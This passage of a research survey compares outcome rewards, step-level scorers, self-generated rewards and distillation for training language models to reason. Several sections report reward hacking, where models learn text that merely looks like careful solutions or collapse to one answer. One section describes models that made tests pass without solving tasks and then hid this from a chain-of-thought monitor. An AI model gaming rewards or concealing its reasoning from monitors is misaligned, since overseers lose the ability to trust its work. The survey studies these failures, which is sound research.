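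A language model can also judge the steps directly, or double-check labels from sampled continuations. This extends step scores to subjects such as law and economics, but the judge's mistakes end up in the labels. Pisano and Navigli get exact labels by restricting the subject to planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A planning program finds the best solution, and each move gets a score from 0 (the rules forbid it) to 1 (it belongs to a best solution). A move that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25. The method produced almost a million labeled steps without any language model or human annotator. Adding them to the usual training data improved step scorers in mathematics and other reasoning, but Pisano and Navigli tested only the scorers, not models trained with their scores.

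Implicit rewards need no step labels at all. PRIME, a method that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, derives them from outcome labels. A second language model learns from attempts marked right or wrong, and its score for token *t* depends on how its probability for that token compares with a reference model's:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{scorer}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(y_t)}$$

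Here β is a constant that sets the scale. A token's score is positive if the scorer gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, such as 0.3 compared with 0.2, and negative if the scorer gives it a lower one. Training adjusts the scorer so that the total score for an attempt predicts whether the answer was right. PRIME keeps updating the scorer while the main model trains. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a pass-or-fail result.

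*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tested implicit scorers trained on 33,000 mathematical problems with eight solutions each. Adding step labels to their training brought no further improvement. The test measured how well the scorers chose among finished answers, so step labels could still help in training a model to reason.

### The early studies

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first broad comparison in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). They trained models on GSM8K and measured how often the answers were wrong and how often right answers rested on flawed reasoning. Feedback on outcomes alone led to about as many correct answers as feedback on steps and needed fewer labels. But it often left the reasoning "flaky", as Palandye, Glick and Kaul put it in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). Good reasoning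 required step labels or a learned scorer that imitated them. With these, the share of correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning fell from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the study most often cited in favour of step-level feedback. It introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on solutions to MATH problems. OpenAI trained one scorer on the step labels and another on whether final answers were correct. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions and each scorer picked one. The step scorer's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome scorer's for 72.4%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the improvement as about 8%, which matches the relative gain between these scores. The two scorers were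 trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that removed this difference.

Lightman and colleagues used the step scores only to select among finished answers, not to train the model that wrote them, so their result doesn't show that step-level rewards teach a model to reason better. Selection is also easier for a scorer, because the candidates come from a model that wasn't trained on the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model changes in whatever way raises its score, including ways that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

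### Rewarding progress

Early attempts to train on automatic step scores beat outcome scorers by only 1–2%, according to *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). Setlur and colleagues attribute the small gain to what the scores measured. Scorers built from sampled continuations usually reward a step by the success rate after it, which also depends on the quality of the earlier steps. A step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% would therefore score higher than one that raises it from 20% to 40%. Rewarding each step by the change in the success rate fixes this.

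A success rate also depends on the model that writes the continuations, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. Using the model in training as its own prover adds nothing, because the standard reinforcement learning update already credits each step, on average, with the change it makes to that model's chance of success. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem after almost any step, so a step that only restates the question scores as well as one that finds the key idea. A very weak prover also scores the two steps the same, because it fails after both.

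The useful provers are in between. One option is to give the model itself several tries at each continuation and count a success if any of them works. Suppose a step cuts the model's chance from 10% to 5%. With four tries, the chance drops from 34% to 19%, so the harm is easier to detect. With 64 tries, it drops only from 99.9% to 96%. This fits the finding that a moderate number of tries works best. Setlur and colleagues also found that a prover weaker than the model in training can help if it separates good steps from bad ones.

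They trained scorers to predict the prover's progress and added the predictions to the outcome reward. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with outcome rewards alone, the combined reward raised accuracy by more than 6% and reached the same performance with a fifth to a sixth of the training samples. That count covers only the main model's training samples. Training the scorers also required continuations from the prover.

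This is some of the best evidence that step-level rewards can improve training. However, the progress scores came entirely from checks of final answers, and nobody judged whether a step was mathematically sound. The experiments therefore support using final-answer checks to reward individual steps, but they don't show that human judgements of reasoning add anything.

### When the step score is the reward

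DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning step-level rewards when it developed R1. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, like other reward models, a learned step scorer is prone to reward hacking and takes substantial resources to retrain. DeepSeek still found step scorers useful for ranking finished answers, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the computing they required.

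A later experiment supports DeepSeek's concern about hacking. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems using GRPO with an answer checker. A second run replaced the checker with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a step scorer, and multiplied the scores of all the steps to get one reward per attempt. The model trained with the answer checker scored 71.11% on GSM8K, while the model trained with the step scorer scored 31.16%.

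The two numbers come from separately trained models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, puts an arrow between them, which makes them look like a drop during a single training run. The gap also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 92.33% with the answer checker and 92.00% with the step scorer.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for reward hacking in a training run on hard problems. The reward from the step scorer rose quickly, but the share of correct answers barely moved. The model's responses averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training, but only 0.03 from a second scorer that was not. Wrong responses with high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and recurring stock words, so the model had apparently learned to produce text that looked like a careful solution.

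Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from another study, in which 43% of the reward a model gained by training against a step scorer disappeared when its responses were rephrased. Rephrasing should have made little difference if the model had gained only by reasoning better. They also report that a step scorer trained in advance becomes less accurate during reinforcement learning, because the model starts writing text unlike the scorer's training examples. Other kinds of verifier also have exploitable errors, but a step scorer makes many judgements in each attempt, so the model has more chances to find one.

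How developers combine the scores also affects the risk. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow it, so one mistakenly high score raises the credit for every step before it. PURE, another method that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes, uses the lowest score in the attempt instead. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that score, and later steps add nothing, so a model can't make up for a bad step by adding high-scoring ones.

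### Step scores as a fallback

A flawed step scorer may still be better than no signal. When all the attempts at a problem fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and this happened often in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed all eight attempts on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of the harder DAPO problems. A full pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better.

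Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller model only on the 2,969 MATH problems it still failed after one pass. After GRPO with the answer checker, the model scored 49.43% on GSM8K. With the step scorer, used in the same crude way as before, it scored 64.52%. The step scorer had done a lot of damage as a general replacement for the checker, but it helped on these problems, where the checker gave every attempt a 0.

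VeriGate, the method they propose, uses the answer checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong attempts. If every attempt fails, it turns to the step scorer and proceeds as follows:

1. Score each step of each attempt.
2. Credit each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in that attempt.
3. Subtract the average credit over all the steps in the group and divide by the standard deviation.
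4. Apply the result to the tokens in that step.

The third operation removes one way to cheat. If a stock phrase raises the credit of every step by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the increase. A phrase that raises the credit of some steps more than others would still be rewarded. The second operation has the side effect that, when all the scores are positive, earlier steps get more credit than later ones regardless of quality. Four steps that each score 0.9 would receive credits of 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9.

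The paper reports improvements of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of the relative gains on six benchmarks, so a small change from a low score counts heavily. On AIME, for example, the larger model's reported gain of 50% corresponds to solving three problems out of 30 instead of two. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

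For the smaller model, most of the benefit seems to come from restricting when the step scorer is used, which Agrawal and colleagues call the gate. Without the gate, VeriGate averages 21.7%, below plain GRPO. With it, even the crude method of multiplying step scores reaches 26.7%. Dr. GRPO, which changes how GRPO scales its updates and uses no step scores, reaches 26.6%. VeriGate's finer credit assignment therefore adds about one point over either alternative.

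Gan and colleagues kept the gate and tried to build a better scorer. Their method, reasoning state propagation (RSP), treats the reasoning after each step as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For every step, the scorer estimates a probability *α* that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability *β* that it repairs an earlier error. If *p* is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is:

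$$p_{\text{new}} = p(1 - \alpha) + (1 - p)\beta$$

Suppose the scorer assigns a probability of 0.95 that the first three steps of the earlier example are valid. Step four has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0, so the estimate falls to 0.19. If the model finds the missing minus sign at step seven, a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.05 raise the estimate to 0.91. Because each estimate feeds into the next, a label on the final answer can also train the estimates for earlier steps. RSP learns from a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of outcome labels.

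Gan and colleagues compared RSP with other scorers on three tasks: finding the first error in a solution, choosing the best of several finished answers, and helping to train Qwen3-4B. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.2% on six math benchmarks.

| Scorer | Trained on | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing an answer | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.4% | 63.0% |
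| Human-label scorer | step labels | 56.6% | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| OVM | outcome labels | 37.6% | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | many more step labels | 70.5% | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| RSP | both kinds | 65.8% | 74.4% | 65.4% |

The human-label scorer chose answers better than random selection did, but using it as a fallback in training eliminated the gain from GRPO. This is direct evidence that success at selection, which Lightman and colleagues measured, doesn't guarantee success in training. Skill at finding errors was also a poor predictor of success in training. OVM, which was trained only on outcomes, was the worst of the four at locating mistakes but led to a much better model than the human-label scorer did.

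RSP's lead over plain GRPO is less secure than the averages suggest, because it comes entirely from AIME, where RSP's accuracy was 38.9% and plain GRPO's was 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, RSP averages 70.7% and plain GRPO 70.9%. A fallback for failed problems should help most on AIME, the hardest benchmark, but AIME is also a small test.

When every attempt in a group fails, adding a correct solution to the group is an alternative to scoring steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) tested this on program-generated puzzles, for which a correct solution is always available. Half the puzzles have no answer, and the model should say so. GRPO struggled, with or without supervised fine-tuning first, because failures dominated early training. The paper's method, ANCHOR, puts the correct solution into each group alongside the model's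 own attempts. One correct solution among seven failures has an advantage of +2.65, so the model can learn from it. ANCHOR stabilized training and improved performance, but it is partly imitation and needs a worked solution to every problem.

### Partial credit for a small model

Step-level rewards also did well with the smallest model in these recent comparisons. Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and changed only the reward. Their step reward is the share of calculations in an attempt that match those in the reference solution, with a penalty for attempts that are much too long.

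| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.73% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |

Although the study is about reward granularity, its GRPO training still applies one number to the whole attempt, so a wrong calculation lowers the reward for the correct ones around it. The step reward adds partial credit, which can distinguish between attempts that all reach wrong answers. It also uses the intermediate results in human solutions, which the outcome reward doesn't have. Either difference could explain the ten-point gap, even if credit assignment within an attempt is no better.

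The abstract says that the step reward also produced more valid reasoning, but the results table contradicts this. On 45 test questions, the share of attempts with well-formed reasoning was 22% for the step reward, 40% for the outcome reward and 56% for the untrained model. The step-trained model wrote long, repetitive solutions, often with contradictions, so matching the reference calculations evidently didn't ensure that the argument connecting them made sense. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward had the highest share of well-formed reasoning, 60%, and lost less than three points of accuracy.

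### Does outcome feedback need much more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain assumptions, a learner rewarded only for the outcome is at a limited disadvantage to one rewarded for every step. In their setting, each step has a true reward, and the reward for the outcome is the sum of these. A learner that sees only the sums can look for step rewards that add up to them. This is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items and the total, which can be done with enough receipts for different combinations of items.

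The theorem limits how far the estimated rewards can mislead someone about the quality of a policy, which is a way of choosing steps. For *n* attempts with *H* steps each, the error is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |*R*| is the number of reward functions considered, and *δ* is the probability that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest value, across every step in every situation, of how often the policy would take that step divided by how often it appears in the data. If the policy relies on steps that are rare in the data, *C* is large and the guarantee is weak. Feedback on individual steps needs the same kind of coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from than step feedback, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps.

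Those polynomial factors can be large. Under this bound, a solution with twice as many steps needs eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. The bound is an upper limit, so fewer attempts may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that the two kinds of feedback are equally efficient in practice.

Coverage is also a demanding assumption for language models. The theorem improves on older results because different attempts can pass through the same situation, as games of chess can reach the same position by different moves. If the situation is the entire text so far, as Setlur and colleagues define it, two solutions never reach the same situation after they diverge. Coverage of steps is then as hard to achieve as coverage of whole solutions. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the guarantee becomes weak for both.

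The theorem also assumes that step rewards and outcomes measure the same thing. But a person can mark a step as false even when the solution reaches the right answer by luck, and checking final answers can't provide that information, however many are checked. Jia and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Uesato and colleagues' finding that step feedback improved the reasoning more than the answers.

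Jia and colleagues study how much information the data contains, not how well a particular algorithm uses it. They suggest that any practical gap between step and outcome feedback probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. GRPO, for example, doesn't estimate step rewards from totals, and it discards groups in which every attempt fails. The gains from VeriGate's fallback are consistent with this explanation. Jia and colleagues also prove that progress, measured with any policy as the prover, can serve as an optimal step reward, while the success rate itself can lead to worse results. This supports Setlur and colleagues' choice to reward progress.

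### Reasons not to grade the reasoning

Even an accurate step scorer could make it harder for developers to find out what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The models often wrote about their plans, so a second model could catch them by reading their reasoning. After heavy training with the second model's verdict as part of the reward, the models still cheated but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

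The penalty had made the text less informative without removing the behaviour. To avoid this, a developer can give the grader only the final answer or the finished program, so that training never directly rewards reasoning for looking good. Training still puts some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer.

Baker and colleagues' result may not apply to step scorers, because they penalized signs of cheating and a step scorer penalizes bad mathematics. A model's written steps can still become misleading, as they did when Agrawal and colleagues' model learned to write orderly solutions to problems it couldn't solve. Grading each step for correctness may also discourage useful exploration. Setlur and colleagues note that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. A scorer that punishes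 every false start would teach the model to avoid false starts or leave them out of its text.

Using step scores only as a fallback reduces this pressure, but perhaps not by much, because the fallback can be needed often. VeriGate grades the reasoning whenever every attempt at a problem fails. At the start of training, the smaller model failed every attempt on nearly half of the MATH problems and more than four-fifths of the DAPO problems.

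## Can a model supply its own learning signal?

Outcome rewards and step-level rewards usually depend on something outside the model, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a separately trained scorer. This limits training to problems that someone has prepared a check for. Several methods try to remove this limit by having the model do part of the work itself, though they differ in which part. Some of the best-known examples of self-improvement still rely on an outside check of correctness.

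### Solutions, problems and judgements

A model can write the solutions it learns from. Zelikman and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes reasoning for a set of problems and trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. When it fails, it is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this step the method's key insight, because it produces training text even for problems the model can't solve from scratch. The correct answers still have to come from outside the model.

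A model can also write the problems it trains on. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2025, a language model invents programming problems of suitable difficulty, solves them, and trains on the results. A program still checks the solutions by running the code, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the model doesn't decide whether it succeeded.

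The outside check disappears only when the model also does the judging. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) treat where the rewards come from and where the tasks come from as separate questions. They warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest self-generated judgement is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use a model's most common answer to each problem in place of an answer key. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same problems that will test it, without seeing their answers. It writes 64 attempts at each problem, and a program extracts the final answers *a*. The reward for attempt *i* is:

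$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } \hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{64} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the attempts, as it would with rewards from an answer key. Papers call the vote a majority vote, but the winning answer only needs more votes than any other.

Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem give the right answer, 25% share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered over many others. The right answer will usually win the vote, and the advantages will be the same as with a perfect answer key. Now suppose only 20% are right and 35% share a wrong answer. The wrong answer will usually win, and GRPO will make the right one less likely.

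| Right answer | Commonest wrong answer | Usual winner | Advantage if right | Advantage for commonest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | right | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 20% | 35% | wrong | −0.73 | +1.36 |

Each update increases the winning answer's share of the model's attempts, so the next vote is more lopsided. Taking more attempts doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. The right answer outvotes it by luck about one time in five with eight attempts, but only about one time in 25 with 64.

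### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Its accuracy on the science questions in GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, TTRL came close to the accuracy of a run trained on the true answers to the same test problems. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on others, so the model had done more than memorize the majority-vote answers.

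Some of the gain probably came from better answering habits. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have rambled or run out of space on problems it could solve. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

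Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B considerably but improve Llama models little or make them worse. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 is therefore better evidence that the votes were informative than a similar gain by Qwen would be.

TTRL improved AIME scores even though the most common answer, which it treats as correct, was right for only 37% of problems at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, 92% of which were still right. When the most common answer is wrong, an attempt that gives a different wrong answer still correctly receives 0. This happened often because the untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of its attempts.

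The 92% accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because a checker that rejected every attempt would be right about 87% of the time for a model that solves 12.9% of the problems. The vote directly reinforces correct answers only on problems where they win. When a wrong answer wins, every positive advantage goes to a wrong attempt, however many of the zero rewards are correct.

### Which votes mislead

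An answer's share of the votes partly indicates whether it is right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 attempts per problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. They identify answers of medium frequency, which were unpredictable, as a major source of wrong rewards.

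GRPO can make this worse because it gives the largest advantages to rare successes. That emphasis makes sense when an answer key determines which answers are correct, but when a vote does, a small winning share suggests that the label is unreliable. When Yu and colleagues removed the normalization, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score after training rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is between one and two problems.

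Their full method, DDRL, leaves out attempts of medium frequency and gives the rest fixed advantages of +1 or −1. It ends with supervised fine-tuning on attempts that match the trained model's most common answers. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after they added each part.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 45.9% | 35.3% |
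| + selection by frequency | 46.1% | 38.7% |
| + fixed advantages | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| + fine-tuning on common answers | 52.9% | 39.8% |

Llama gained most from the selection, as expected from the diagnosis, but Qwen gained most from the fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the winning answers whether or not they are right. Misleading votes therefore don't seem to have been Qwen's main problem.

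### Rewarding confidence

Votes work only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. A model's confidence can serve as a reward for any text. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses GRPO but replaces the outside reward with "self-certainty". This measures how far the model's predictions for each next token are from a uniform distribution *U*, which gives every token in the vocabulary *V* the same probability. For an attempt *o* with |*o*| tokens:

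$$\text{self-certainty}(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(v)\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at position *t*.

Entropy minimization follows a similar idea. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

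Training can reward attempts with low average entropy, or adjust the parameters to reduce entropy directly. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Neither formula depends on whether the likely token is right. These rewards help only if the model tends to be more confident when its reasoning is good, and training can weaken that link by making the model confident about everything.

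*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor roughly matched GRPO with an answer checker in mathematics and transferred better to programming, but the runs were short. Gupta and Joshi report that self-certainty held up for 150 steps when the current model did the scoring, but that the model being trained exploited a frozen copy of itself near step 100. Other studies found that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs.

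### When agreement becomes the goal

Shafayat and colleagues show most clearly what can happen when self-training continues. They used the same vote as TTRL but trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ordinary problem sets and tested it on separate competition problems. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did in training with an answer key, and it peaked at about double its starting level.

On the difficult DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy that training with the true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then fell sharply, while the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because all the attempts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model, which correctly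 calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0.

Unanimous groups produce no update, so nothing in the reward then pulls the model back towards solving problems.

Zuo and colleagues write that their vote mitigates reward hacking, which seems to contradict this result. The number of problems may explain the difference. AIME 2024 has only 30, so the model can soon settle on an answer to each, and the updates stop. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when they trained on AIME. They suspect that a large supply of new problems keeps pushing the model towards agreement until giving one answer to everything becomes easier than solving each problem, but they haven't tested this directly.

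The same pattern later appeared with other rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by He and colleagues, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, in which every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse. In one run that used votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable runs collapsed by about 1,000 steps. R1-Zero's training with automatic checks ran for about ten times as long, though steps vary in size between studies.

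Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** A labeled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, was enough to find the point where accuracy peaked.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took votes from the untrained model once and kept those answers as the labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the untrained model agreed with itself most. The model kept improving over three passes through them and roughly matched ordinary training on the full set.

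Fixed labels helped here, although freezing Intuitor's scorer made the scorer easier to exploit. The difference is probably that fixed labels store the answers, while a frozen scorer still has to score new text. The model can't change a stored answer, and answering 0 to everything no longer earns a high reward. With a frozen scorer, the model can search for text that gets too high a score.

### A model as its own judge

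A model can also judge which of its own attempts are better. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), the model from each round of training scores the data for the next. The scores are used for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. If a model that reasons better also judges better, the learning signal could improve along with the model.

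Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, tested this idea on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Their model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, writes eight attempts at each question. A copy of the model listens to the recording and compares the reasoning in each pair of attempts. For *K* attempts, the judge's reward for attempt *k* is:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} c_{kj}, \qquad c_{kj} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \text{ wins} \\ 0.5 & \text{for a tie} \\ 0 & \text{if } k \text{ loses} \end{cases}$$

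Training adds this to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format. Every 200 steps, the current model replaces the judge if its accuracy on a batch of training questions is no lower than the old judge's. The table gives accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (correctness and format only) | 74.6% |
| A different model, never updated | 75.1% |
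| The model itself, updated every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| The model itself, updated every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| The model itself, updated every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| The model itself, updated every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

The results slightly favour a judge that improves. The gap between the best judge and no judge is 15 questions out of 1,000, and Fan and colleagues trained each version only once and chose the 200-step interval using this same test. The model with the self-judge also beat the model without a judge on three other benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.1 points, which makes it less likely that the benefit was luck. Those comparisons leave out the frozen judge, so they don't show that updating the judge helped.

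AudioRSI also still uses the answer key, both in the reward and in the test that a new judge must pass. Its results are evidence that a model's judgements can add to an outside check, but they don't show that those judgements can replace one. The recording may also help, because the judge can reject reasoning that mentions a sound it doesn't detect there. A judge of text-only problems often has nothing comparable to check against.

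### Sharpening, and the limit it implies

Votes, confidence scores and self-judgements all draw on what the model can already do. A model may be able to recognize a good answer that it produces only some of the time. Training on its own judgements makes it produce such answers more often, so it no longer has to generate many candidates and choose among them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call this effect "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The same training also makes bad answers more likely when the model happens to prefer them.

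A standard result in reinforcement learning makes this exact for a fixed label. Suppose that training maximizes the reward minus *β* times a penalty for diverging from the starting model *π*<sub>0</sub>. The best possible distribution over responses *y* is then:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the others, training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. If that factor is 10, a right answer that starts at 40% rises to 87%. In the other example, the wrong answer rises from 35% to 84% and the right one falls from 20% to 5%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that, with votes, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is right.

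If training on one problem didn't affect the model's answers to others, a model trained on its own majority votes could at best learn to give its most common answer every time. Its pass@1 then couldn't exceed the accuracy of its original votes. On AIME 2024, TTRL ended close to this limit, reaching 40.2% accuracy when the original votes were 37% accurate.

But a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning from a correct vote on one problem can improve its reasoning on another and change which answer wins the vote there. Zuo and colleagues report that trained models were more accurate than the original votes on every benchmark they checked. On AMC, another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its original votes.

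This shows that training can take a model past the accuracy of its original votes, though the model may not have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. If the untrained model often failed to finish its answers, its votes would understate its ability, and training could improve on them by teaching it to finish its answers.

Clearer evidence that a model can improve beyond sharpening would start with one that already answers reliably, given a suitable prompt and enough tokens. After training without labels, the model would have to solve new problems that its original majority vote got wrong, and these would have to outnumber the problems it could no longer solve. The strongest evidence would be a solution to a problem that the starting model never solved in thousands of attempts, because sharpening only makes the model's existing answers more likely. The improvement would also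 have to last through long training and appear in models other than Qwen.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of vote-based training in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Pass@1 still stayed flat or rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve, which offset the losses in the average.

A small amount of outside information can fix mistaken votes that self-training would otherwise reinforce. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the weight of each vote using an outside tool's results, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't automatically win. Gupta and Joshi report that this method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool accepted were right. In another study they describe, accepting a winning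 answer only after a proof checker had confirmed it gave an average accuracy of 35.40%, compared with 35.56% for training with the true answers. A third study obtained labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

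## Is imitating a stronger model better than learning from a reward?

A model that learns only from its own judgements has no outside source of correction. A stronger model can provide one, even for problems without an answer key. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's solutions or token probabilities. Distillation has beaten reinforcement learning in several direct comparisons, often with much less compute. The usual explanation is that a teacher provides far more information about each attempt than a pass-or-fail check does.

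### How much information a reward carries

Information theory measures a result by how hard it was to predict. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail check of one attempt carries this many bits on average:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

A pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit of information per attempt on average, however long the attempt is. At a 1% success rate, a failure gives only 0.01 bits because it was almost certain, while a success gives 6.6 bits but happens only about once in 100 attempts. Right-or-wrong verdicts on all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's training attempts would fit in two-thirds of a megabyte.

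A teacher model's feedback grows with the length of the text it scores. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits of information per attempt, while distillation provides a number proportional to the attempt's length in tokens. For a 10,000-token attempt, an answer checker returns one verdict, while a teacher can return 10,000 scores.

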